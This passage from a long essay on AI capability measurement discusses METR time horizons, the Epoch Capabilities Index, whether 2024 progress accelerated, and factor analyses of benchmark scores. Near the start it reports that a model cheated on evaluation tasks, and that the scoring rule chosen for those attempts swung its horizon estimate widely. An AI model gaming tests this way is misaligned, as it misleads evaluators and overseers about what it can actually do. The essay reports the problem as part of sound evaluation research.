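|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress.

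None of the three rules solves the problem. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the resulting values robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

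### Newer readings and messier work

METR (2026) based its September capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained contest in training a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual argument. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand and come without confidence intervals.

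The update also included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The original study showed signs of this weakness. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on both.

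Data from real work at OpenAI allow a rough comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula, fitted to the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, far below a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents what AI can do in practice. But much of the gap may come from whose time each organisation uses to set task length. A task that takes a contractor 40 hours would take someone 5 to 18 times as fast about 2 to 8 hours. The two results could be compatible if OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the code.

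Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A single time horizon for "research" would average over that difference.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. The same rough calculation is consistent with this, giving an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, or one doubling every five months, which is fairly close to METR's trend. The two horizons grew at different rates because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which lowered the fitted slope from 0.69 to 0.46. The 80% values are less certain than the 50% values because both lie well below the shortest tasks in the table, which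 take two hours. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if staff began to delegate harder work, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

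## Whether equal steps on a scale are equal gains in capability

The same models' progress since late 2024 looks steady on the ECI but runaway on METR's time horizon. The leading models' ECI scores have risen in an almost straight line, at 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Their time horizons have doubled every few months, which on an ordinary graph is a curve that keeps getting steeper.

Both graphs can be accurate because they show nearly the same thing in different units. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A straight line on the index is therefore an exponential curve in minutes, and the data don't show which unit, points or minutes, represents the same gain in capability at every level.

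### How one graph turns into the other

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that neither graph shows amounts of capability. He compared models' time horizons with their raw scores, the share of METR's tasks that each model completed. Each 6-percentage-point increase in raw score corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so a rise from 50% to 62% would correspond to a horizon about four times as long.

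If a test has 100 tasks, with six that take people one to two minutes, six that take two to four minutes, and so on, each doubling of a model's time horizon raises its raw score by about six tasks. METR fits a curve to the results on individual tasks, but because every model attempts every task, a plain count of successes contains most of the same information.

METR timed people separately from the models, so this pattern is a finding rather than true by definition, as Lewis acknowledges. He thinks it reflects how people work, because the time someone needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A doctoral student in mathematics could answer an exam question that would take Lewis weeks with a textbook, but few would conclude that the student is thousands of times better at mathematics. Lewis's view is supported by research on how long people take to answer test questions,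 which finds that the logarithms of the times roughly follow a bell curve and that a given difference in ability multiplies the time by a constant factor.

On that view, capability is closer to the logarithm of the horizon, and the straight line represents progress better. But the data are equally consistent with minutes being the real unit of capability and raw scores being a compressed version of that scale.

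### What follows if minutes measure capability

The 50% horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes added by this single version update would represent more progress than all earlier AI development combined. Lewis considers this conclusion absurd and therefore rejects the claim that capability is proportional to the horizon.

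The individual figures are uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the same update was only about 40% as large as all the growth before it. But the argument doesn't depend on this pair of models, because any quantity that doubles every six months grows more in its latest seven months than in all the time before. Changing the unit or adding a constant doesn't avoid this, because neither changes the relative sizes of the steps.

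Anyone who accepts the result and says that capability really is exploding would have to apply the same measure to people. The gap between a child and a mathematician would then span many orders of magnitude, and an AI system could be 100 times better than the average expert and still be well below the best humans. The reductio relies on intuitions about the size of steps, so it isn't a proof, but much of the appeal of METR's measure is also intuitive.

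A more practical defence is that employers pay by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as productive. The evidence is poor. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found effects on their productivity between −20% and +20%, with many caveats. Lewis considers money the least bad measure because people care about it directly. But willingness to pay for an upgrade measures its value rather than the capability it adds. A trend can also be unsafe to extend even when its unit is natural. A commenter on his post noted that on current growth, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

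### How the link function sets the size of a step

The index avoids the absurd result about Opus 4.6, but which of its steps count as equal depends on the choice of link function. The ECI uses a logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped line, on which the expected score rises linearly from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. The table shows the capability gain that each of three score rises on one benchmark represents under each function, with the first gain set to 1.

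| Rise in score | Logistic curve | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.30 |

If four models released a year apart score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, progress looks steady if we assume that scores follow a logistic curve as capability rises, but it appears to slow sharply if we assume they follow a clipped straight line.

The logistic curve and the clipped line fit the real scores almost equally well. In cross-validation, Ho and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.864 with the logistic curve and 0.868 with the clipped line. On the data used for the fit, the logistic curve did better by a similarly small margin. More data can sometimes show which curve is better. Chess ratings, for example, moved from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. For AI benchmarks,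 the corresponding evidence would come from scores near 0% and 100%, which are the least informative.

Lewis doesn't think the choice changes the overall picture much. Index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a graph that keeps only the models' order looks similar. Rank is still a bad measure of the speed of progress, because it depends on how often companies release models. If a company released 100 small upgrades instead of one large one, there would seem to be a burst of progress.

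### Rasch, two-parameter and Mokken models

The index rests on the stronger assumption that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in difficulty and slope. Psychometricians have models with both stronger and weaker assumptions than this.

| | Assumed curve | Effect of one more unit of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch model | Logistic, with one slope for all questions | Multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question |
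| Two-parameter model | Logistic, with a separate slope for each question | Multiplies the odds by a factor that varies between questions |
| Mokken scaling | Any curve that rises | Undefined, because only the order has meaning |

In the Rasch model with a slope of 1, an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.72. This raises an AI model's success rate from 50% to 73% on one question and from 12% to 27% on a harder one. Chess ratings work the same way, so a lead of 100 points gives about a 64% chance of winning whether the opponent is strong or weak. Truong and Koyejo explain that the Rasch model is known as "the measurement model" partly because the number of correct answers contains all the information the test gives about ability.

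To get these equal steps, a test-maker has to remove every question whose slope differs from the rest. Even then, the steps are equal only in the odds of answering test questions correctly. If a model's odds on mathematics questions double twice, it has made two equal gains on the test, but its ability to do mathematics may not have grown equally each time. Lewis describes such a scale as a suitable measure of test performance, when the aim is to measure ability.

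The ECI uses the two-parameter model because benchmarks differ a lot in slope. Ten index points multiply a model's odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI but only about 2 on WeirdML. The scale still has definite intervals if every benchmark follows a logistic curve, so that on each one, whether it tests geography or programming, a rise from 50% to 73% represents the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. Lewis doubts this and says real benchmarks follow the curve with varying accuracy.

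Mokken scaling doesn't require the curves relating capability to benchmark scores to follow a particular formula, so it can't determine the distances between models' capabilities. Cubing every model's capability value and adjusting each benchmark's curve to match would change those distances but leave all the predicted scores the same.

### Lessons from human testing

Psychologists have argued over this problem for decades. Joel Michell objects that psychometricians assume mental traits are quantities and build that assumption into their models. The makers of classical IQ tests, for example, rank people by total score and fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are therefore equal by definition.

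Michell also points out that in the logistic models, the distances between people come from inconsistent results. If tests became so precise that everyone above a question's difficulty passed it and everyone below failed, a person who passed ten questions would rank above one who passed nine, but nothing would show how far apart they were. It seems strange that a real quantity should disappear when measurement improves. Lewis suggests the possible reply that inconsistency may be part of the ability and not an error in measuring it. A chess player's strength, for instance, might just be a tendency to win more or less often.

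The closest human equivalent to the ECI is the attempt to put school tests for different ages on one scale. A test for eight-year-olds has little in common with one for fourteen-year-olds, so researchers link them through tests for the ages in between. According to Lewis, some methods make the scale shrink as children get older and others make it expand, and there is little evidence to decide between them. One method can therefore make children's learning appear to speed up while another makes it appear to level out. The ECI also uses much less data than ability tests do. It has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, whereas an ability test may draw on hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of people.

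The intervals can be unstable, as estimates for the GPT models show. Ho and colleagues put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 0.61 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 0.99, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that the later step felt smaller because there were many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. In later data from Epoch AI, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, is at 104.6, GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150, so the steps are 21 and 24 points. InstructGPT's uncertainty interval runs from 80 to 112, so the earlier step could be anywhere from 14 to 46 points even if GPT-4's value were exact.

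### The case for reading the index linearly

Epoch AI claims that equal steps on its index are equal gains in capability, but says that other things people care about need not change linearly with index points. It also interprets a change in the slope of index scores over time as progress speeding up or slowing down.

The best evidence that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability is that the scale has simple relationships with other quantities. Ho and colleagues fitted the scale without using release dates or training compute. Capability still rose roughly linearly with time, with the logarithm of the time horizon and, within a family of models, with the logarithm of training compute. Physicists had a similar reason to trust their temperature scale. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree slightly because the liquids expand differently, and physicists had to refine both theory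 and instruments repeatedly to arrive at a scale that works across thermometers.

For AI, the relationships are much looser. Ho and colleagues had enough compute data for only three families of four models each. In two of the families, capability rose by 0.18 and 0.20 units for each unit of log compute. In the most capable family, LLaMA 3.1, it rose by only 0.12, and they could not explain the difference. The straight line over time may also partly result from how people make benchmarks. Developers design new benchmarks to distinguish current models from their near successors, so the tests get harder as the models improve.

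The index probably contains more information than a ranking. People can compare the sizes of some gaps without a unit. For example, the difference in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Lewis accepts that capability is closer to linear in the index than in the index raised to the 250th power. Such judgments rule out absurd scales, but claims about the speed of progress need a much more exact scale.

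### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

The claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 depends more than any other on the scale's intervals. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the leading models' capabilities and estimated from the data that the lines met in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 units a year before that date to 0.689 after it. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration.

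Ho and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, for which they knew the true trend. When they made capabilities suddenly grow twice as fast, the method detected the change within two to three months at moderate noise. But when they included no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that an acceleration had happened by only about 2.6. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

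A later Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, used data back to December 2021 and found that progress rose from about 8 to about 15 index points a year in April 2024. It warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

The most thorough check is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and compared how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a scale built from mathematics benchmarks. For all three, the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a one-off jump between them and growth two to three times as fast for the reasoning models. On the fourth measure, a scale built from the second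 version of WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

#### An acceleration in the tests

A smooth change of scale cannot remove a sudden break in a trend. If a score rises by 1 unit a year until it reaches 10 and by 2 units a year afterwards, its square rises by 20 a year just before the break and 40 just after, so the rate still doubles. Rescaling can create or hide a gradual acceleration, but a scale can create a false break only if it changes abruptly at about the level that models had reached in 2024.

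Lewis argues that the tests did change at about that level. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If models' knowledge had been improving slowly and their reasoning quickly, both at constant rates, a single capability score would increasingly reflect reasoning as reasoning tests replaced knowledge tests. The score would then rise faster even though neither ability had sped up.

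Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI's fit puts on extreme values. A change in what the tests measure would produce steeper slopes, because new models' scores would rise quickly on the newer tests. But Lewis acknowledges that the steeper slopes could have other causes. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark with questions of similar difficulty distinguishes models more sharply but over a narrower range, and the fit can correct for that. Older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes because most of the models tested on them were already close to full marks.

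METR's suite also combines two kinds of tasks. The easiest quarter are mostly single actions that take seconds, and most of the rest are longer pieces of work. Longer tasks separate models more sharply because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 50-step task 36% of the time, compared with 61% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. Raw scores started to climb faster at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks.

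One result suggests that a single curve doesn't fit both kinds of task. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%, though fewer failures should not make a model look less capable. The extra passes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

#### Which evidence separates the two explanations

The agreement between the index and METR's horizons is weaker evidence than it seems, because both move from simpler tests to multi-step ones at around the same level of capability. The mathematics scale isn't independent of the index either, because it uses benchmarks that are also in the index.

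The date of the break is no better as evidence, because a method that makes two lines meet will put the break too early if there was also a sudden jump. With growth of 6 points a year before September 2024 and 14 after it, a jump of just over 3 points would move the estimated break back to April. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* observes that the faster trend in time horizons seems to begin in February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and that several models without reasoning lie on it. This seems to count against reasoning models as the cause, but a jump could also explain the early date. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint allows.

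A better clue is that models without reasoning kept improving at 6 points a year while reasoning models improved at 14. If the scale were simply stretched above a certain level, both groups should have sped up on reaching it. The comparison is limited, however, because the two groups' scores hardly overlap. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.4 in September 2024, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason, scored only 137.4 seven months later. A shift in the tests towards reasoning would also favour reasoning models, so the difference in rates counts against a stretched scale but not against a change in what the scale measures.

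WeirdML supports Lewis more directly because it is a single benchmark rather than a series of tests joined together. Epoch AI offers two other reasons why WeirdML shows no acceleration. The benchmark allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

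To tell whether progress really accelerated or only appeared to because the benchmarks changed, researchers would need to give the same questions to models from well before and well after 2024. The test would need enough easy and hard questions that no model scored close to 0% or 100%. The evidence so far favours a real speed-up in mathematics and programming, the fields where developers concentrated their training. It doesn't establish that the rate of progress doubled, or that progress sped up in work whose results are harder to check.

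## How many dimensions benchmark scores contain

Lewis's argument that the tests changed around 2024 works only if knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities. If a single ability determined scores on every benchmark, the scale would still measure the same thing after reasoning tests replaced knowledge tests. Researchers have used statistical methods to count the dimensions in AI benchmark scores, and their results range from one to eight, partly because they studied different models and tests, and partly because they used different rules for deciding which dimensions to include.

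### Principal components

Suppose many models have scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Researchers usually first standardise the scores so that each benchmark has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 12. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. Each later component is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, and its variance is the next eigenvalue. The 12 eigenvalues add up to 12, so a component with an eigenvalue of 6 accounts for half of the total variance.

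The calculation is short if every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.79. No benchmark stands out, so the weights are all equal, at 1/√12. A plain sum of the 12 scores has a variance of 12 × 1 + 132 × 0.79, because each score adds its own variance and each of the 132 ordered pairs adds a covariance of 0.79. Dividing by 12 to allow for the weights gives:

first eigenvalue = 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69

If every pair of 12 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79, the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix would be 9.69, or 81% of the total variance, and the other 11 would be 0.21 each. Real data can come close to this. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks and a first eigenvalue of 9.53, or 79.4% of the variance.

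A large first eigenvalue doesn't show that there is only one ability. Suppose six of the benchmarks test knowledge and six test reasoning, with correlations of 0.9 within each group and 0.7 between the groups. The table compares this invented case with the previous one.

| | Average correlation | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs at 0.79 | 0.79 | 9.69 | 0.21 |
| Two groups of six | 0.79 | 9.70 | 1.30 |

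In both cases, the first component is the overall average and accounts for 81% of the variance. Only the second eigenvalue differs. In the two-group case, the second component is the difference between a model's knowledge and reasoning scores and accounts for 11% of the variance.

### Factors and rotation

PCA describes all the variation in the scores, including variation that is peculiar to one benchmark. Factor analysis tries to separate this from what the benchmarks share. With two factors, it assumes that:

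score on benchmark b = λ_b1 × F_1 + λ_b2 × F_2 + u_b

F_1 and F_2 are the model's values on the two latent factors. The loadings, λ_b1 and λ_b2, measure how strongly the benchmark depends on each factor. The last term, u_b, is unique to the benchmark and includes both random error and any ability that no other benchmark in the set tests.

If there is only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should correlate at 0.72. If some benchmarks correlate with each other more strongly than the product of their loadings, a second factor may be needed. If all pairs correlate at 0.79, one factor with loadings of √0.79, or about 0.89, reproduces every correlation exactly. That factor accounts for 79% of the total variance but 100% of the common variance, which is the part the benchmarks share.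 Studies report both kinds of percentage, and the two kinds aren't comparable.

Analysts can also describe the same scores using different axes, just as people can locate a place in a city by its distance north and east of the centre or by its distance along two diagonal streets. Changing the axes is called rotation. In the two-group example, one analyst might report a general ability and a smaller contrast between knowledge and reasoning, while another might report knowledge and reasoning as two abilities that correlate at 0.78. Both descriptions fit the scores equally well, so a study that finds several correlated factors doesn't necessarily contradict one that finds a general factor.

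### Deciding how many factors to keep

Unrelated benchmarks would still correlate slightly by chance in a limited sample of models, which would push some eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis accounts for this by generating many sets of random scores with the same number of models and benchmarks as the real data. It keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in 95% of the random sets.

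Zhu applied parallel analysis to the scores of 96 models on 12 benchmarks. The first factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.79 to be kept, and the second needed one above 1.57. Their eigenvalues were 9.53 and 0.91, so the analysis kept one factor. Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, also kept one. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a closer fit and penalises extra parameters, favoured four factors.

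These rules can disagree, as in the two-group example. Kaiser's rule would keep two factors, because the second eigenvalue is 1.30. Parallel analysis of 96 models would usually keep only one, because 1.30 is below 1.57. With several thousand models, the random eigenvalues would all be close to 1, so parallel analysis would keep both. Finding one factor can therefore mean that a second dimension doesn't exist, or that it is too small to detect in the sample.

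### Why studies find one factor, three or eight

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to apply these methods to language models, using HELM, a large collection of language tasks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used results from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, on tests chosen because they seemed to match abilities known from human intelligence research. For *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) evaluated the models themselves on a larger set of tasks. Zhu and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to individual questions on the Open LLM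 Leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose the number | Factors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity | Three, correlated |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Comparison with human abilities | A general factor and one for knowledge and reading |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a target of 85% of variance | Eight |
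| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6, by question | Comparison of six structures | A general factor and one for each benchmark |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | One |

#### The effect of the models and tests

Burnell and colleagues found three factors, comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict the next word in ordinary text), which together accounted for 82% of the variance. Language modelling formed a separate factor largely because the sample mixed models with and without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). For example, the largest InstructGPT model scored 3.58 on reasoning and 0.47 on language modelling, while BLOOM, an untuned model,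 scored −0.01 and 1.06.

The benchmarks that Zhu took from Artificial Analysis include no test of next-word prediction, so an analysis of them could not find this factor. The benchmark scores may contain fewer dimensions only because the tests cover fewer kinds of task.

The estimates from 29 models are also fragile. Two versions of InstructGPT scored above 3 on reasoning and no other model scored above 1.04, so the reasoning factor probably depends heavily on those two. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is near 0 when the factors reproduce the observed correlations well, was 0.26. Psychometricians usually want less than about 0.08. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the poor fit and the small sample. Their Bayesian analysis, which estimates the number of factors from the data, also gave three.

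A large sample can contain many near-copies of the same model, so Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar scores or similar names, which reduced their sample from 3,862 to 591. Their results barely changed under looser rules that left 1,599 or 2,415 models. They chose tests to represent four human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Apart from the general factor, they found only one group, which combined subject knowledge with reading and writing. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on different mental tests.

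Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance, with a loading above 0.76 on every benchmark. They also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. But scores on Raven's matrices in picture form, where the model must find the missing piece of a visual pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests the single factor partly reflects which benchmarks the researchers included. A set with many picture puzzles might well have produced a second factor.

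#### The effect of the rule

Maimon and colleagues found the most factors, using the most permissive rule. Kaiser's rule does not account for chance, and random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would typically produce well over a dozen eigenvalues above 1. Some of the eight factors are weak. The strongest loading on the one they call social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so it accounts for only 14% of the variance in the task that represents it best.

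Other checks make it less likely that all eight factors arose by chance. Maimon and colleagues repeatedly removed a random 30% of the models and measured how far the factors rotated, where 0 degrees means no change and 90 degrees means no relation. The average rotation was below 14 degrees. When they extracted only six or seven factors, some of the eight merged or disappeared. When they extracted nine or ten, the original eight rotated by at most 26 degrees. This is evidence that the factors are stable within one set of models, although the reduced samples still shared most of their models. They call eight a compromise between statistical support and interpretability, and don't claim it is the one correct number.

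The eight factors are useful mainly for describing differences between models that an overall score does not show. Two models had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, but had different strengths across the factors. The factors had no advantage for ranking models overall. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores correlated with Arena ratings at 0.73, while a plain average of the task scores correlated at about 0.86.

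Factor names also deserve some caution. Maimon and colleagues used language models to name each factor after the tasks with the highest loadings, and these tasks don't always have an obvious theme. One factor combines the summarisation benchmark SQuALity with a mathematics benchmark, perhaps because both reward exact answers. BBQ, the social-bias benchmark whose scores partly reflect reasoning, had one of the two highest loadings on Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor, but in the eight-factor analysis it belongs mainly to a factor for drawing fine-grained inferences from short texts.

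### Comparing structures question by question

Most of these studies used exploratory factor analysis, which infers from the data which tests belong together. Hardy and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify several structures in advance and test how well each one fits the data. They used answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. Fitting every question at once would have taken too much computing power, so they drew repeated samples of questions and combined the results.

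They compared six structures:

- **Independent factors:** each benchmark tests its own ability, and the abilities are unrelated.
- **One general factor:** a single ability affects the answers to every question.
- **Hierarchical:** a general ability influences six benchmark abilities, which in turn influence the answers.
- **Correlated factors:** there are six benchmark abilities that can correlate in any pattern, with no general factor.
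- **Bifactor:** a general ability influences every answer directly, and each benchmark also has its own ability, unrelated to the general one and to the others.
- **Correlated bifactor:** the same as the bifactor structure, except that the six benchmark abilities can correlate with one another.

Hardy and colleagues measured how well each structure reproduced the correlations between questions and how well it predicted answers not used to fit it. In the table, AUC is the probability that the structure gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted probability of a correct answer and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

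| Structure | RMSEA (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Mean absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Hierarchical | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| **Bifactor** | 0.05 | **0.95** | **0.21** |
| Correlated bifactor | **0.04** | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The bifactor structure is the best overall. The correlated bifactor structure has a slightly lower RMSEA but predicts new answers much worse, which is a sign that its extra flexibility lets it overfit to accidental patterns in the sample.

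The evidence for a general factor comes mostly from correlations between scores on different benchmarks. Independent factors predict answers almost as well as the bifactor structure, but they have the worst RMSEA because they imply that these scores are unrelated. Adding separate benchmark abilities to a general factor improves prediction, raising AUC from 0.90 to 0.95, which supports including them too.

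This result is compatible with studies that found one factor in overall benchmark scores. When each benchmark contributes only one number per model, the analysis can't distinguish an ability that only that benchmark tests from random error, so it puts both in the unique term. Answers to individual questions can separate them, because an ability specific to one benchmark will keep scores on its questions correlated after the analysis has accounted for general ability.

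None of the six structures, even the one with seven factors, fully explained how the questions were related. Many of the 4,000 models are modified versions of a few originals, so they are far from independent, and the sample contains less information than its size suggests.

### How much of the general factor follows release date

Abilities can also correlate because they improve over the same period. Suppose scores on two benchmarks each correlate at 0.6 with release date and are otherwise unrelated. They will then correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. A sample that covers several years of progress could therefore show a strong general factor even if models released at the same time differed in many unrelated ways.

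Zhu tested this with Artificial Analysis's results as of 6 July 2026. The data covered 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Zhu excluded those with too few scores, which left 421. The main analysis uses only the 96 that had results on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid work or tasks that require software tools. The other eight test academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following.

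Zhu set four hypotheses and a threshold for each before the analysis. File records show that Zhu saved this plan 59 minutes before capturing the data. Zhu acknowledges that these records come from the working computer and are weaker evidence than a timestamp from a public registry.

The first hypothesis was that one factor would dominate. Zhu tested this by extracting three factors, because a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition. The first factor's squared loadings added up to 7.79, and those of the other two to 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor's share was 7.79/10.45, or 74.5%, well above the threshold of 50%. The share rose to 94.5% when Zhu used the models' ranks instead of their scores, and to 90.2% when each model appeared only once.

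The second hypothesis concerned release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, subtracted it, and repeated the factor analysis on what was left. An adjusted score measures how much better or worse a model did than a typical model released on the same date. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 with each other and each at 0.6 with date, for example, the adjustment lowers their correlation to 0.67.

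The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one more than twice as large. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points and reports the result as a failure. Missing the threshold by 0.1 points means little in itself, particularly because Zhu had based it on a misreading of an earlier study. The drop was 24.1 points with one entry per model, and 16.5 points among the 58 configurations with known training compute.

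The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are more capable partly because developers have found better ways to train them. It therefore can't show that the general factor is an illusion, but it does show how closely abilities correlate among models of the same age, which is what a buyer choosing between current models needs to know. In older samples, model size may have had an influence similar to that of age, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the general factor often serves as a proxy for size.

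### Whether economic benchmarks measure something separate

Zhu's third hypothesis was that the four economic benchmarks would form their own factor after date adjustment. Parallel analysis again kept only one factor, so the hypothesis failed.

If one extracts three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks do form a group, with their highest loadings all on the same factor. These loadings range from 0.50 for τ²-Bench, which tests tool use in conversations with customers, to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1, which tests tasks on a computer's command line. But the factor isn't purely economic, since a harder set of command-line tasks that Zhu had classed as scientific coding loads on it at 0.82, and a test of broad knowledge loads on it at 0.69. It also correlates at 0.67 with the factor for hard reasoning. Zhu treats the pattern as a hypothesis for a future study.

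Zhu tested the fourth hypothesis with predictions instead of this structural test. Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other 11, using either the average score on those benchmarks or three factors extracted from them. To keep the comparison fair, Zhu repeatedly divided the models into five groups, estimated the factors and the prediction formula on four groups, and made predictions for the fifth.

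| | Average score | Three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 77.1% | 80.8% |
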